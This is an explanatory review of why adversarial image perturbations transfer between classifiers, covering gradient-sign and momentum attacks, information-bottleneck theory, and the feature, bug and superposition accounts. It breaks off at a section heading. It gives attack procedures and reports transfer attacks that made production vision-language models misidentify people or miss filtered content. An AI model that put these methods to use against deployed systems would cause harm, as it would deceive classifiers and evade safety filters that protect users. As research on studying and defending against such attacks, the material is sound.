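# Why adversarial examples transfer between models: shared features, the information bottleneck and the evidence from black-box attacks

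## Adversarial examples, transfer attacks and mutual information

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. To a person, the altered image looks much like the original. An image built to fool one model will often fool others, including models with a different architecture and different training data. Researchers call this transfer. It matters in practice because an attacker who cannot inspect a system can prepare images using another model and submit them. It is also a puzzle about what classifiers learn, since separately trained networks have no obvious reason to make the same mistakes.

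One explanation for transfer is that classifiers rely on some of the same patterns in images. Qi, Gao and colleagues (2024) based an attack on this idea in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Information Bottleneck Constraints*. Their information-bottleneck-induced transferable attack (IBTA) discourages a perturbation from depending on the details of the image it is added to. Following their argument requires a few concepts from the literature on attacks and from information theory.

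### Classifiers, losses and the limit on pixel change

A classifier is a function f that takes an image x, represented as a list of pixel values, and returns one of k labels. A neural network computes a probability for each label and returns the most likely one. The loss J(x, y) measures how badly the network does on an image whose correct label is y. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on a fixed set of images. An attacker instead changes an image's pixels to increase the loss, without changing the weights.

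Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who gave adversarial examples their name, looked for the smallest change that moves an image to a chosen wrong label while every pixel stays in its valid range. Most later work on transfer fixes the size of the change beforehand and looks for the highest loss within it:

maximise J(x + ε, y) over ε, subject to |εᵢ| ≤ r for every pixel value i.

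Here ε is the perturbation and r is the most that any pixel value may change, though many papers on attacks use ε for this limit. The limit is usually 16/255, which is 16 levels in an 8-bit image, or about 6% of the full range. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) adopt it as common practice in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks.

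The original argument for such a limit supported a smaller one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reasoned that a sensible classifier should ignore any change smaller than the precision of the image format. A limit of 16/255 is sixteen times that precision, so "imperceptible", the standard word in this literature, somewhat overstates how small the changes are.

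### Gradient-sign attacks

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image holds one number per pixel value, and each number gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses only the signs of these numbers and moves every pixel value by the full limit in one step:

ε = r · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such a crude step works by starting with a linear model, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel value moves by r in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by r·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. For a fixed r, the shift therefore grows with the size of the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so when r is 16/255 the output shifts by roughly 9,400m. They argued that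 neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable for the same reason.

A single step relies on the loss being close to linear all the way out to the limit. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio replaced it with many small steps in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). The literature calls their attack the basic iterative method or I-FGSM. With a limit of sixteen levels and T = 10 steps it runs as follows:

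1. Start from the clean image, x₀ = x.
2. Feed the current image xₜ to the model and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Discard the sizes of the gradient's entries and keep their signs.
4. Move each pixel value by α = r/T, here 1.6 levels, in the direction of its sign.
5. Clip any value that has left the valid range of 0 to 255.
6. Return to step 2 until ten steps are complete.

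Ten steps of 1.6 levels add up to 16, so no pixel value can overshoot the limit. A value moves the full 16 levels if its gradient keeps the same sign, and ends where it began if the sign flips at every step. The variant called PGD (projected gradient descent) starts from a random perturbation and allows any step size, so it also has to clip the perturbation back inside the limit, as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains.

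These attacks are untargeted, meaning any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label y* and tries to make the model return it. The procedure is nearly the same, except that the attacker computes the loss for y* instead of y and takes steps that reduce it. Targeted attacks are harder, and Wang and colleagues allow 300 steps for them, compared with 10 for untargeted ones.

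### Attacking a model without access to it

Step 2 needs the model's gradient, and therefore its weights. An attack made with access to the target's weights is called a white-box attack. Transfer matters in the black-box case where the attacker knows neither the weights nor the architecture of the target model and cannot send it trial images. Other black-box attacks do send trial images, and search using either the target's output scores or only the labels it returns. An attacker can also train an imitation of the target on its answers, but Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, judged that this takes too many queries to be practical for a dataset as large as ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs with a thousand classes.

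An attacker who can't query the target gets no feedback from it, so they run the attack on a surrogate model whose weights they have, then submit the finished image to the target. The attack succeeds only if the perturbation transfers. The transfer rate is the share of perturbed images that succeed on the target, which for untargeted attacks means the share that the target misclassifies. Some targets would have misclassified a few of those images even without the perturbation, so Dong and colleagues chose 1,000 ImageNet images that all the models in their study classified correctly before any change.

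The first report of adversarial examples, by Szegedy and colleagues, was also the first to show that they transfer. The researchers split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half and a third network on the other, then found the smallest perturbations that made the first network misclassify every test image. The perturbed images raised the second network's error rate to 26.2% and the third's to 5.9%, whereas random noise of about the same strength gave 2.6% and 2.4%. A perturbation only just large enough to fool the first network is less likely to fool another. When the researchers increased the standard deviation of the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that strength still gave under 3%.

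Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered densely among ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that such pockets would be unlikely to coincide across models. They also observed that different models often give an adversarial example the *same* wrong label, which makes transfer harder to explain. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier (softmax regression) both erred, the linear classifier gave the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which is much less linear, did so 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks trained on the same task all resemble one linear classifier, and so are vulnerable to small changes in the same directions. They acknowledged that this explains only some of the errors that transfer. Later researchers shifted their focus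 from linearity to features, particularly non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse.

### Momentum

The iterative attack almost always fools the surrogate, but its adversarial examples transfer to other models less well than those from the cruder single-step attack. Dong and colleagues compared this to overfitting. Greedy steps climb to a nearby peak of the surrogate's loss, and that peak may exist because of a quirk in the surrogate's decision boundary that no other model has.

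Their remedy, MI-FGSM, which Qi and colleagues call MIM, keeps a running total g of past gradients and steps in the direction of the total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁).

Gradients vary a lot in size from one step to the next, so the attack divides each one by the sum of its absolute values to put them on the same scale. The decay factor μ sets how much past gradients count. At μ = 0 the attack is plain I-FGSM, and at μ = 1, the value that transferred best in their tests, all past gradients count equally. Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel value over three steps are +5, −2 and +4 in some small unit. I-FGSM moves the value up, down and up, a net gain of one step. With μ = 1 the running total is 5, 3 and 7, which stays positive, so the value moves up three times.

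The table shows two experiments, both using untargeted attacks at the usual perturbation limit. Dong and colleagues used Inception v3 as the surrogate network. Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 and tested the images on seven other networks and five defences; the last column is the unweighted average over those twelve.

| Attack | Inception v3 (the surrogate) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Average of twelve targets, ResNet-50 as surrogate |
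|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 33.1% |

The attacks rank in the same order in both studies, which were nine years apart and used different surrogates, so the benefit of momentum looks solid. The reason for it is less clear. Dong and colleagues measured the angle between successive perturbations and found that momentum steadies their direction, which fits their explanation that it helps the attack escape poor local maxima. They also mentioned that a steadier direction makes the overall perturbation larger, since fewer pixel values reverse direction, and that a larger perturbation may transfer better simply because of its size. A comparison at a fixed limit per pixel cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

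Adversarial examples still transfer to current models, as they did between the small networks of 2013. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, prepared images on publicly available models and used them to attack six production vision-language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They report success rates of 22% to 100% in making the models misidentify a person or miss content they should have filtered.

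### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

IBTA rests on a claim about how much a perturbation depends on its image, and information theory supplies the measure. The starting point is entropy, the uncertainty in a random variable A:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2 and in nats when they are natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.811 bits, and a variable that never changes has an entropy of 0 bits.

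The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a)/q(a)].

The divergence of p from q is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. It depends on their order, so the divergence of the three-in-four coin from the fair coin is 0.189 bits, but in the other direction it is 0.208 bits.

Mutual information is one particular KL divergence. It compares the actual joint distribution of two variables with the distribution they would have if they were independent:

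I(A;B) = D( p(a,b) ‖ p(a)p(b) ) = H(A) − H(A|B).

The right-hand form gives the everyday reading: the uncertainty about A, less the uncertainty that remains on average once B is known.

Take a set of photographs, half of dogs and half of cats. Three quarters of the dogs stand in bright light and three quarters of the cats in dim light. Bright dogs and dim cats then each make up 3/8 of the set, and dim dogs and bright cats 1/8 each. If light and species were independent, each of the four groups would make up 1/4. The mutual information between light and label is therefore

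2 × 3/8 × log₂(3/2) + 2 × 1/8 × log₂(1/2) = 0.439 − 0.250 = 0.189 bits.

The other form also gives 0.189 bits, because the label has 1 bit of entropy and 0.811 bits remain once the light is known.

Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|C), is the mutual information of A and B within each value of C, averaged over the values of C. It can differ a lot from the unconditional mutual information, I(A;B). Suppose an attacker adds one of two fixed noise patterns to each photograph. Let E be the pattern, Y the label and X the image, reduced for simplicity to its brightness.

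| How the attacker chooses the pattern | Information E carries about X | The same, given the label Y |
|---|---|---|
| By the light | 1 bit | 0.811 bits |
| By the label | 0.189 bits | 0 |
| By tossing a coin | 0 | 0 |
| Always the same pattern | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the attacker looks only at the label, but its patterns still carry some information about the light because light and label are correlated in this set. Among the dogs alone, the pattern never varies, so the conditional mutual information is zero. IBTA penalises this conditional mutual information, so it lets a perturbation depend on the class but discourages dependence on anything else in the image.

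### The data-processing inequality

Processing cannot add information about the source. If A influences C only by way of B, then C carries no more information about A than B does:

I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B).

The condition is that A → B → C forms a Markov chain, meaning that once B is known, A and C are independent. The proof takes two lines and uses the chain rule, which splits the information that B and C jointly carry about A in two ways:

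I(A;B,C) = I(A;B) + I(A;C|B)

I(A;B,C) = I(A;C) + I(A;B|C).

Under the Markov condition I(A;C|B) is zero, so I(A;B) = I(A;C) + I(A;B|C). Mutual information is never negative, and the inequality follows.

Without the condition, the inequality can fail even in simple cases. Let A and B be two separate fair coin tosses, scored 0 or 1, and let C be their sum. B carries no information about A, but C carries half a bit, because half the time the total is 0 or 2, which reveals both tosses. That information reaches C directly from A rather than through B. The example is relevant here because an image with a perturbation added to it is also a sum.

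### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, used mutual information to say what makes a summary of data a good one. Their example is speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, yet it keeps all the words. What counts as relevant depends on a second variable, and someone who wanted to identify the speaker would need a different summary. They therefore start from a signal X and a relevant variable Y, such as a label, and look for a possibly random rule p(z|x) that turns X into a summary Z. The best rule minimises

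I(X;Z) − β·I(Y;Z).

The first term increases the objective by one for every bit the summary keeps about the signal, whether or not that bit is relevant to the label. The second term lowers the objective by β for each bit the summary keeps about the label. When β = 0, only the first term remains, and mapping every input to a single point minimizes the objective. As β grows without limit, the summary becomes as detailed as the signal allows.

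Suppose an image consists of two independent fair bits, a shape that determines the label and a background unrelated to it. A summary that keeps neither bit scores 0, one that keeps only the shape scores 1 − β, and one that keeps both scores 2 − β, where lower is better. Keeping the background raises the score by 1 at any β, while keeping the shape lowers it only when β exceeds 1.

Because the rule produces Z from X alone, the three variables form a Markov chain Y – X – Z, and *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) factorises their joint distribution as p(x)p(y|x)p(z|x). By the data-processing inequality, the second term, I(Y;Z), is at most I(X;Y), so no summary can carry more information about the label than the signal does, as *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, points out. The inequality also gives I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z),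 so for any β below 1 the best summary carries no information about X.

Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the optimal rule:

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) · exp( −β · D( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z) ) ).

An input x goes mostly to summaries z that predict nearly the same labels as x. If two photographs differ in every pixel but give the same label probabilities, they are assigned to each summary with the same probability, so the summary does not distinguish them. The KL divergence in the exponent follows from the minimisation and was not chosen as a measure of distance between images. The solution is implicit because p(y|z) on the right depends on p(z|x), which the formula defines, so Tishby and colleagues solve it by iteration. They also assume access to the joint distribution p(x,y). That distribution is unknown for photographs, so anyone who applies the objective to images has to estimate or bound its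 two terms.

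## Evidence that different classifiers share features

If two networks respond to the same pattern in an image, a perturbation that alters this pattern can mislead both, even if the attacker has the gradients of only one. This is the shared-feature explanation of transfer. It implies that perturbations that transfer should contain patterns that help classify ordinary images, and that those that don't transfer should lack such patterns. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on small photographs.

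### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the explanation its best-known form. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the usefulness of a feature is its average agreement with the label:

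usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ].

A feature is useful if this average is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has applied the most damaging permitted perturbation to every image:

robust usefulness = E[ min over ε of y · f(x + ε) ].

A useful, non-robust feature agrees with the label on average on ordinary images but disagrees with it on average under attack. Suppose two features each take the value +1 or −1 and match the label on 80% of images, so that each has a usefulness, or average agreement with the label, of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If a permitted perturbation can shift the first feature by 0.2 against the label, its average agreement under attack is still 0.4, so it is robust. If the same perturbation can shift the second by 1.8, its average drops to −1.2, so it is non-robust. The shift can turn +1 into −0.8 and −1 into +0.8, so a classifier that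 uses the sign of this feature will be wrong on every attacked image.

Ordinary training selects features that are useful for classification, whether or not they are robust. Ilyas and colleagues argue that non-robust features are common in image data, that networks rely on them, and that networks trained separately on similar data will learn similar ones. If so, a perturbation that reverses such a feature in the surrogate will also reverse it in the target.

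### Training a network on wrong labels

Their main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain anything useful for classification. It uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and goes as follows:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on the training images.
2. Pick a target class for each training image.
3. Run a targeted PGD attack on the ResNet-50 until it assigns the image to the target class.
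4. Store the perturbed image with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the stored images only, then test it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

The attack limits the length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared values) to 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, changes each by about 2.3 levels out of 255. A person would therefore still see a dog in a photograph labelled "frog", and the whole training set would look mislabelled.

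Ilyas and colleagues built two versions of the training set. In one, they chose each image's target class at random, so the visible content of an image had almost no relation to its label. In the other, the target was always the next class in the list, so every dog was labeled "frog". The second version is the harder test, because a network that learns from the visible content will misclassify every dog in the test set. They repeated both experiments on Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

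| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target as label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on nine equally common classes. The new networks scored far higher without training on correct labels, so the perturbations must have carried information that networks use to recognize the target classes.

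A control experiment supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the next-class set using an adversarially trained network, which has learned from attacked images with correct labels and resists small perturbations. Attacking such a network should alter few non-robust features. A classifier trained on this set scored only 5.8% on the ordinary test set, but 65.5% when the test labels were also shifted by one class, so it had learned to match the visible content to the wrong label. When the set was built with the ordinary ResNet-50, the classifier scored 43.7% on correct labels and 16.2% on shifted ones, so it had relied mostly on the perturbations.

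They also built training images that keep mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. For each original image, they started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until the network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original. A network trained on the new images in the ordinary way reached 85.4% accuracy on the clean test set and 48.2% under attacks of length 0.25. The same training on the original images gave 4.5% under those attacks. When they built the images from an ordinary network's features instead, accuracy under attack was below 1%. The training method was the same in all three cases, so a classifier's vulnerability depends partly on its data.

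To test the link with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class set and recorded each one's accuracy on clean test images. They also measured how often adversarial examples made on the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained network of each architecture. The architectures that learned more from the perturbations were also fooled more often, and the pattern held for targeted attacks. However, five architectures is a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides the features they learn.

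### Leakage and distillation

*Distill* published several objections to the relabelling result, together with replies. In one, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether robust features might account for the accuracy after all. With random targets, an image's visible content starts out unrelated to its label, but the attack can add a faint trace of the target's visible features, and a network could learn from that trace. Goh took ten linear features from a robust classifier, features whose robustness he could verify exactly, and trained a linear model on them alone. On the random-target set the model reached 23.5% accuracy, well above chance, so some robust information had leaked. On the next-class set it reached 6.8%, below chance, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy there. The lower figure in the table, 43.7%, is therefore safer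 to rely on.

Wallace (2019) raised a different objection in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. He showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, had it label all 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the clean test set. He also used a digit classifier to label photographs of clothing, and a network trained on those photographs and labels reached 91% accuracy on handwritten digits. Wallace explains these results as distillation, meaning that a new network can learn much of how a trained network classifies from the labels it assigns, including the wrong ones.

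Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the description was accurate but did not count against their argument. The relabelling experiment works even when the new network has a different architecture, so the new network must be learning features from the original rather than copying its weights. If those features were useless, the new network would do badly on clean images. This seems right about transfer, because the shared-feature explanation requires only that one network can learn the features another relies on. Wallace's results still weaken a step in the original argument. A network can learn from wrongly labelled images that have no perturbations, so such learning does not by itself prove that perturbations contain useful features.

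### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Better evidence on that point came from a critic. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to build adversarial examples with no useful features in them. He trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack and ten more from different random starting weights. For an image with correct label y and target class y*, his attack minimises

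J(x + ε, y*) + average over i of Jᵢ(x + ε, y),

where J is the loss of the attacked network and Jᵢ that of the i-th helper. The first term falls as the attacked network moves towards the target class. The second falls as the ten helpers become more confident in the correct label, so the attack avoids any change to which they respond.

Nakkiran then tested the images on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not used in the attack, and counted a transfer only when the new network predicted the target class. He also repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of perturbation.

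| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Transfer to a new network | Retrained network, correct labels | Retrained network, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 per pixel value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

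Nakkiran constructs perturbations that fool the attacked network almost every time but almost never fool another. A network trained on the perturbed images learns nothing useful from the perturbations and instead learns to match the visible content to the shifted labels. Nakkiran calls such examples bugs, meaning faults in one trained network that correspond to nothing in the data.

Nakkiran also showed that bugs can arise when the data contain no fragile patterns. His artificial task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can solve it and withstand perturbations of up to 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised the wrong labels, and a perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped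 the training after one epoch, the network was robust.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from features, and that removing bugs will not eliminate these. They added that Nakkiran's examples strengthen the link between features and transfer, since the set fell on the trend line in their plot of learnability against transfer rate.

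Nakkiran's experiment, though meant as criticism, supports the theory's link between transfer and usefulness for training more strongly than the original experiment did. The original found a correlation across five architectures, whereas Nakkiran deliberately changed the perturbations to remove whatever ten other networks respond to. The changed perturbations no longer transferred to an eleventh network and were no longer useful for training. However, all eleven networks had the same architecture and training data, so the result concerns what networks of one design have in common.

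### Measuring how often attacks use features

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (January 2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, present a test for how often ordinary attacks produce each kind of adversarial example. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and average the copies' predicted probabilities. For each adversarial example, they measure the Jensen–Shannon distance (a symmetric measure built from the KL divergence) between the average predictions for the clean and perturbed images, then divide it by the typical distance between real images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the perturbation changes the copies' average prediction about as much as switching to a real image of the other class would, while a score near 0 means it works only on the attacked network.

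The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples that scored below 0.10 on CIFAR-10. All the examples came from targeted PGD attacks on a ResNet-50. Sharpness-aware training looks for weights at which the loss changes little when the weights change slightly.

| Limit per pixel value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
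| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Against an ordinary network, weak attacks mostly find bugs, while stronger ones mostly alter features that the copies also use. Crawford and colleagues infer that bugs need smaller perturbations, and that the gradient leads towards predictive features once the perturbation limit is large enough to change them. Bugs also appear to lie in sharp dips of the loss, which would explain why sharpness-aware training removes many of them. That training leaves the features as fragile as before. Altering them took an average perturbation of 0.013 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, with or without sharpness-aware training, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

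The score measures transfer to copies of the network, so it cannot independently prove that examples transfer because they use features. Crawford and colleagues offer two checks that do not depend on how the copies respond to each image. First, they applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes from training to perturbed images. Examples from an ordinary attack at 16/255 kept their target label 95.1% of the time, as expected if the perturbation had added a pattern that the network recognises in real images. Examples made by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time, and in 85.7% of cases the network went back to the original image's label. Second, they repeated the relabelling experiments. Ordinary perturbations gave 62.0% test accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with the next class, while non-transferring ones gave 11.3% and 7.8%.

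The copies share one architecture and one training set, so a high score is limited evidence that a black-box attack would succeed. With perturbations limited to 8/255, nearly every example that fooled the ordinary network also moved the copies' predictions. Yet in ImageNet tests by Dong and colleagues, at twice that limit, the plain iterative attack on Inception v3 fooled ResNet-152 only 16.2% of the time. The comparison is loose because the datasets and the type of attack differ. It still suggests that many surrogate-specific features (patterns that the surrogate uses and the target does not) are shared by networks of the same architecture, rather than confined to a single training run. Such features would count as data features in the test by Crawford and colleagues but still fail to transfer to a different architecture.

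### Features that depend on the training method

All of these experiments use networks trained with labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features are also useful in self-supervised learning, which uses images without labels. They considered three methods: contrastive learning, which matches altered versions of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Non-robust features were useful for supervised classification but of little use under these methods, while robust features and ordinary images remained useful. Li and colleagues call non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts".

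The finding is compatible with the explanation of transfer between supervised classifiers, since those networks could all be relying on the same shortcut, but it suggests that they may not share these features with networks trained in other ways. If Li and colleagues are right, a perturbation that alters non-robust features should transfer less well to a target with a self-supervised representation. An attacker would then do better to alter robust features, though these are harder to change within a small limit.

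Li and colleagues also report that self-supervised networks trained on robust features remain largely vulnerable to strong attacks, and suggest that robust features alone may not be enough for robustness. Crawford and colleagues interpret this kind of gap differently. They argue that a dataset cannot force a network to use robust features, because a feature depends on how the network processes the image as well as on the image itself. In their replication, an adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy under attack at 8/255, while an ordinary network trained on the "robust" images kept 2.0%. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the second network scored below 0.10, so bugs could not be the main cause, and non-robust features had come back.

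### A theorem about two accurate classifiers

It is possible to derive common perturbations without assuming that classifiers share features at all. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved that two classifiers which usually agree must have many adversarial perturbations in common, provided that the images come from a certain kind of source. Their assumptions are:

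- A generator g produces every image from a list z of d independent, normally distributed numbers, called latent variables.
- The generator is smooth, so that a small change in z makes only a small change in the image. In the simplest case the image changes by at most L times the change in z.
- The two classifiers give different labels to at most a share δ of the images.
- No class takes up too much of the data: the share that the first classifier assigns to any one class, plus δ, is at most one half.

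Under these conditions, for a randomly drawn image, the probability that some perturbation of length at most r changes the answers of both classifiers is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp( −(r/L)² / 2 ) − 2δ.

With r = 2L and two classifiers that always agree, this comes to 0.83. If they disagree on 5% of images, it is 0.73. Whether 2L is small compared with the length of an image depends on the number of latent variables, d. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their average length equals the average length of z, which is at least √(d − 1). With L = 1 and d = 10,001, the perturbation has length 2 and the images have an average length of at least 100.

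The result rests on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that in a high-dimensional normal distribution, any region that holds half of the probability lies within a short distance of almost every point. Suppose the first classifier labels at most a share ½ − δ of images "dog", and the second labels "dog" at most a further share δ that the first does not. Then at least half of all images are labelled "dog" by neither classifier, so almost every image that both label "dog" lies close to one that both label as something other than "dog". Because the generator is smooth, a short distance between latent variables produces only a small change in pixels.

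The theorem makes it unsurprising that common perturbations exist, but it explains little about how attacks transfer in practice. An attacker who follows the gradients of one model won't necessarily find such a perturbation. The theorem also doesn't explain the difference between the rows of Nakkiran's table, where two perturbations of the same size fool the same network but only one transfers. Its assumptions are open to doubt as well. Fawzi and colleagues point out that the argument applies to every classifier, including human vision. If people really are robust to small perturbations, then smooth generators with many latent variables are a poor model of natural images.

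### Features that overlap inside the network

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to fragile patterns in the data, while a more recent explanation attributes it to how networks store what they learn. Interpretability researchers often treat each feature as a direction in a layer's activation space. If a layer has more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so some must overlap. This is called superposition. For instance, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes scores for 1,000 classes from a layer of 512 dimensions.

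The overlap causes interference. If feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with each direction of length 1, a reading of feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i.

On ordinary images only a few features are active, so their overlaps with a class direction add little to the reading for that class. An attacker can activate many features at once. If the class direction overlaps with a hundred other features by 0.05 each, and the attacker nudges each feature by 0.1 in the helpful direction, the reading rises by 0.5. Each nudge contributes only 0.005, and the features may have nothing to do with the class.

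Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, extended this to transfer. They built small linear networks that receive evidence for k classes, squeeze it through a layer of m dimensions, with m smaller than k, and must then name the class with the most evidence. Because the true answer can be recomputed after any perturbation, they could tell a real adversarial example from an input whose correct class had changed. They also derived the best possible attack. To move the network from class s to class t, it changes the evidence for class i in proportion to

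vᵢ · (vₜ − vₛ).

PGD, which does not use the formula, found nearly the same perturbations as the formula predicted, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When m equalled k, the network could keep all classes at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

The formula contains only products between directions, and these do not change if one rotates the whole arrangement. Two networks whose features have the same relative angles therefore have the same best attacks, even if their weights look unrelated. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the data set those angles, because a network arranges features that often occur together so as to limit their interference. They tested this with three kinds of training data and 45 pairs of networks for each:

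| Training data | Arrangement of features across networks | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs occur independently | Varies freely | 5% |
| Inputs occur in pairs | Fixed within each pair | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes in a ring occur together | Nearly identical | 98% |

This is the clearest available demonstration of a cause of transfer, because the experimenters controlled how similar the networks were and the transfer rate changed accordingly. The experiments used networks with two linear layers and artificial inputs.

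With real images the evidence is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and three other image collections, with a narrow layer before the output. They measured how an attack's pixels push each class other than the original and the target, and compared this with what the overlaps in the last layer predict. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.89 with a layer of two dimensions and 0.16 with one of ten. But the two-dimensional network was only 58.7% accurate, compared with 89.3% for the wider one, so the theory predicted attacks best in a network too inaccurate for practical use. Without a narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 under light weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and 0.79 under heavy weight decay, which makes the network use fewer dimensions. Networks trained from different starting weights developed similar overlaps, with correlations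 between 0.80 and 0.99. The theory requires this similarity for transfer, but the transfer rates in the table are from the artificial task.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks that store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, they found that more superposition generally made a network more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In real networks, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition. They used ImageNet versions of ResNet-18 with different degrees of adversarial training and, having no direct measure of superposition, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations from a few active features at a time, and its errors should be larger when more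 features overlap. The errors were smaller on the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis know of no other explanation for this, but adversarial training changes a network in many ways, and a simpler set of features might also be easier to reconstruct.

The two explanations are compatible. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but do not rule out other causes. Gorton and Lewis reinterpret the relabelling experiment, arguing that perturbations can teach a new network because they contain interfering combinations of features that really are useful. The accounts differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the pattern in the image, whereas under superposition the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features interfere with it. Similar data and training lead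 to transfer on either account.

### The choice of surrogate

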